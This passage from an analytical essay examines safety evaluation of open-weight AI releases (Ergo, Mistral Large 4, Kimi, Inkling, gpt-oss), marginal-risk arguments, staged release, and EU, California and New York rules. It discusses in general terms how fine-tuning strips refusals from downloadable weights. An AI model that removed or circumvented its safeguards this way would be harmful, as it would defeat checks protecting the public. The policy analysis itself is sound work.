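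The card also recommends that businesses add classifiers around Inkling. This is good advice for a company that runs a chatbot, but it does nothing to stop an attacker.

### Ergo, Large 4 and Kimi

Amazon released Ergo with open weights on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) introduced it with benchmarks covering coding, science and office work. These show that Ergo is capable, but not how dangerous it could become after fine-tuning.

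*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), a report on another Amazon model, shows the kind of evidence the company can produce. It combines automated tests, including WMDP and questions on laboratory protocols, with studies of how much the model helps people. An equivalent assessment of Ergo would also need to include an attack on the weights, since anyone can now fine-tune them.

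The French company Mistral opened a preview of its trillion-parameter model, Large 4, through its own servers on 6 October and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. The preview could have revealed problems before the release became irreversible, but Mistral had announced the schedule before it had any evidence from the preview. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that three more weeks of training raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence. Any safety test on the original preview would therefore have been out of date for the released weights.

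Mistral advertised the weights as "advancing the frontier of open models in agentic coding and cybersecurity", which makes a marginal-risk argument hard to use in those fields. OpenAI and Thinking Machines could argue that equally good open models already existed, but a developer whose open model leads in cybersecurity has to show either that the model still can't do serious harm or that its benefits outweigh the added risk.

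Competitors of the Chinese company Moonshot AI have published some of the evidence on its Kimi models. Wallace and colleagues included Kimi K2 in their biology tests, without fine-tuning it. The Inkling card gives scores on a set of adversarial requests: 54.1% for Kimi K2.5, 65.6% for Kimi K2.6 and 78.0% for Inkling. Those scores describe how the models behave as released, so they don't show what an attacker could get from the weights.

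The gap matters for other companies too. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest among open models on eight of the nine public benchmarks in Amazon's comparison. A developer who claims in December 2026 that its model adds nothing to existing open models is therefore probably comparing it with Kimi, and that claim depends on accurate measurements of what Kimi can do without safeguards.

### Objections to marginal risk

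A series of open releases can gradually reach a dangerous level even if each one adds little risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous skill, that models become dangerous at 60, and that each new release scores three points more than the last. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the seventh release scores 61. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and say that open releases should also be judged on absolute risk to prevent it.

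Open models also help developers build their successors. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Inkling's final training phase used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5. A release can therefore both raise the baseline and make it easier to raise again.

In June 2026, Opus 4.8 was the hosted model that answered Fable 5's blocked requests. By December, Ergo, a downloadable model, scored 65.4% on Amazon's private software-engineering test, while Opus 4.8 scored 40.8%. The test covers ordinary engineering rather than hacking, but the results show how soon a downloadable model can outperform a recent hosted one.

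The argument also depends on who releases first. If two companies have equally dangerous models, the second to publish adds almost no risk because the first has already added it. A company could therefore wait for a less careful competitor to publish, then cite that release to justify its own. Assessing one release at a time also misses the models' combined effect. Withdrawing either model alone would achieve nothing, but withdrawing both would help if copies were not already in circulation.

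Critics can also attack the measurements. OpenAI's testers had far better equipment than most attackers, but they admit that their training sets were small and their agent software was basic. They also had no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws to train on. A state could do better on all three counts. Attackers will also have methods invented after the tests. These weaken the argument from marginal risk somewhat less than the inability argument, because a new technique will often improve the older open models as well. But a technique may improve one model more than another, and then testers have to repeat the comparison.

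### Defenders and staged release

Supporters of open weights reply that a release helps defenders too. Thinking Machines gives the example of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, whose winners fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. OpenAI turned gpt-oss into safety classifiers that others can adapt. Much of the research on how easily refusals can be removed also depended on open weights. If those models had been closed, everyone, including their developers, would have a less accurate idea of how weak refusals are.

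These benefits are real, and they matter more in cybersecurity than in biology. A defender who finds a software flaw can often repair it within days, whereas a laboratory that learns of a new pathogen may need months to develop and produce a vaccine. Even in cybersecurity, the argument doesn't show that defenders need the weights of every model, since some defenders could do the same work through a monitored service.

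Thinking Machines proposes releasing a model in stages. A developer would start with a limited group of users, widen access while monitoring for misuse, let customers fine-tune the model on the company's servers, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports it. Hosted fine-tuning gives users much of the freedom of open weights, but the company can still monitor their use and cut off access. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in this proposal because it sells such a service, called Tinker, but the reasoning holds up. A model kept at an intermediate stage can still be withdrawn, and outsiders get time to attack it and repair the systems it threatens.

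Inkling skipped most of these stages. Its weights were available for download on launch day, about two weeks before Thinking Machines published its proposal, although the four outside testers had earlier access. The company has not yet decided what evidence should allow a model to move from one stage to the next, and says it will publish criteria and stop conditions later. Without them, staging can simply delay a release the company has already decided on.

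### The European code

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Open models in this category are not exempt from those duties. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to comply, and OpenAI, Amazon and Mistral have signed it.

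The code's safety and security chapter calls for tests of the model both with and without its safeguards. Appendix 3 requires testers to "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and match the skill of realistic attackers, and lists fine-tuning as one method. Testers should also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how the developer releases the model.

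This last condition comes close to distinguishing absent capabilities from unreachable ones. The code allows a developer to count a barrier as a safeguard, but a refusal that is adequate on a company's own servers could provide almost no protection once the model can be downloaded. The code's examples of safeguards include filtering the training data, teaching a model to refuse, and initially withholding the weights. It doesn't rank them or set a minimum for how difficult a barrier must make it to recover a capability.

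The code partly accepts arguments from marginal risk. Under Commitment 6, a company need not protect a model's weights against theft if the model is less capable than one that anyone can already download. The code also permits lighter testing of a model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model". But a company can't use a model as a reference if it has reasonable grounds to believe that model's risks are unacceptable. This helps guard against the problem of accumulating releases, since a careless competitor's model would not qualify.

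Under Measure 4.2 of the code, a developer may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, and it must send the EU's AI Office a report justifying that decision. The report must also set out the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The developer chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the code does not fix how strong the justification must be.

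Mistral's Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters. Under the rule of six calculations per parameter per token, it would pass the threshold after training on about 34 trillion tokens. If it did, Mistral must give the AI Office a safety report, whether or not it publishes one. The public may see only a summary of that report.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and how they reduce that risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

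SB 53 doesn't specify whether developers must test a model without its safeguards, and it doesn't require them to fine-tune an open model before release. A company could follow OpenAI's method or rely on refusal rates, as long as it described the approach in its framework and kept to it. The law also doesn't distinguish between a capability that is absent and one that users can't reach. Its provision on protecting weights covers only "unreleased model weights", so it no longer applies once a developer has published them.

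SB 53 is stricter about marginal risk than the arguments for releasing gpt-oss and Inkling. It excludes risks from information that people can already get in similar form, but only if they can get it "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer may therefore discount the risk of its model repeating a dangerous procedure from a textbook, but not one available only from a rival's chatbot.

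The law requires a developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments, but not to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that said it had removed a dangerous skill, after easily restoring it in its own tests, might well break that rule.

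Many open models may fall outside the law's scope. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. Inkling, with 41 billion active parameters, would reach the computing threshold after training on roughly 400 trillion tokens. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, but an efficient model can become quite dangerous while staying below the threshold.

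New York nearly adopted a stricter standard. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It would also have required them to describe how they tested whether someone could misuse or modify the model. Developers of open-weight models would have found it difficult to comply without considering fine-tuning. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act requires developers to disclose how they assessed a release rather than show that it was reasonable. Its duties were due to begin in January 2027.

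### Company frameworks

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and note that most risk management in the industry is still voluntary. These frameworks usually call for assessing what a model can do, then adding safeguards if it can do too much. Amazon, for example, reports in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* that it checks its Nova models against critical thresholds using "maximal capability assessments", and puts safeguards in place before deploying any model that reaches a threshold.

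That procedure leads naturally to an inaccessibility argument for a hosted model above the threshold. The argument works for an open model only if the safeguards survive tampering, and most methods tested so far don't, which is why OpenAI needed gpt-oss to stay below High.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also allowed the company to relax its own requirements if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The last condition limits a race to the bottom but doesn't prevent one, because each company can keep weakening its safeguards as long as they remain slightly stronger than a competitor's.

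In practice, the company sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the model has passed. OpenAI told METR that its decision on gpt-oss was "a holistic process" based on test results, possible attackers and safeguards. Some judgement is unavoidable, since no single score captures how dangerous a model is. But outsiders can't show that a model has failed an unpublished standard. Governments have not consistently published standards either. When the US issued its order against Fable 5 in June 2026, there was no public test that Anthropic could have met beforehand.
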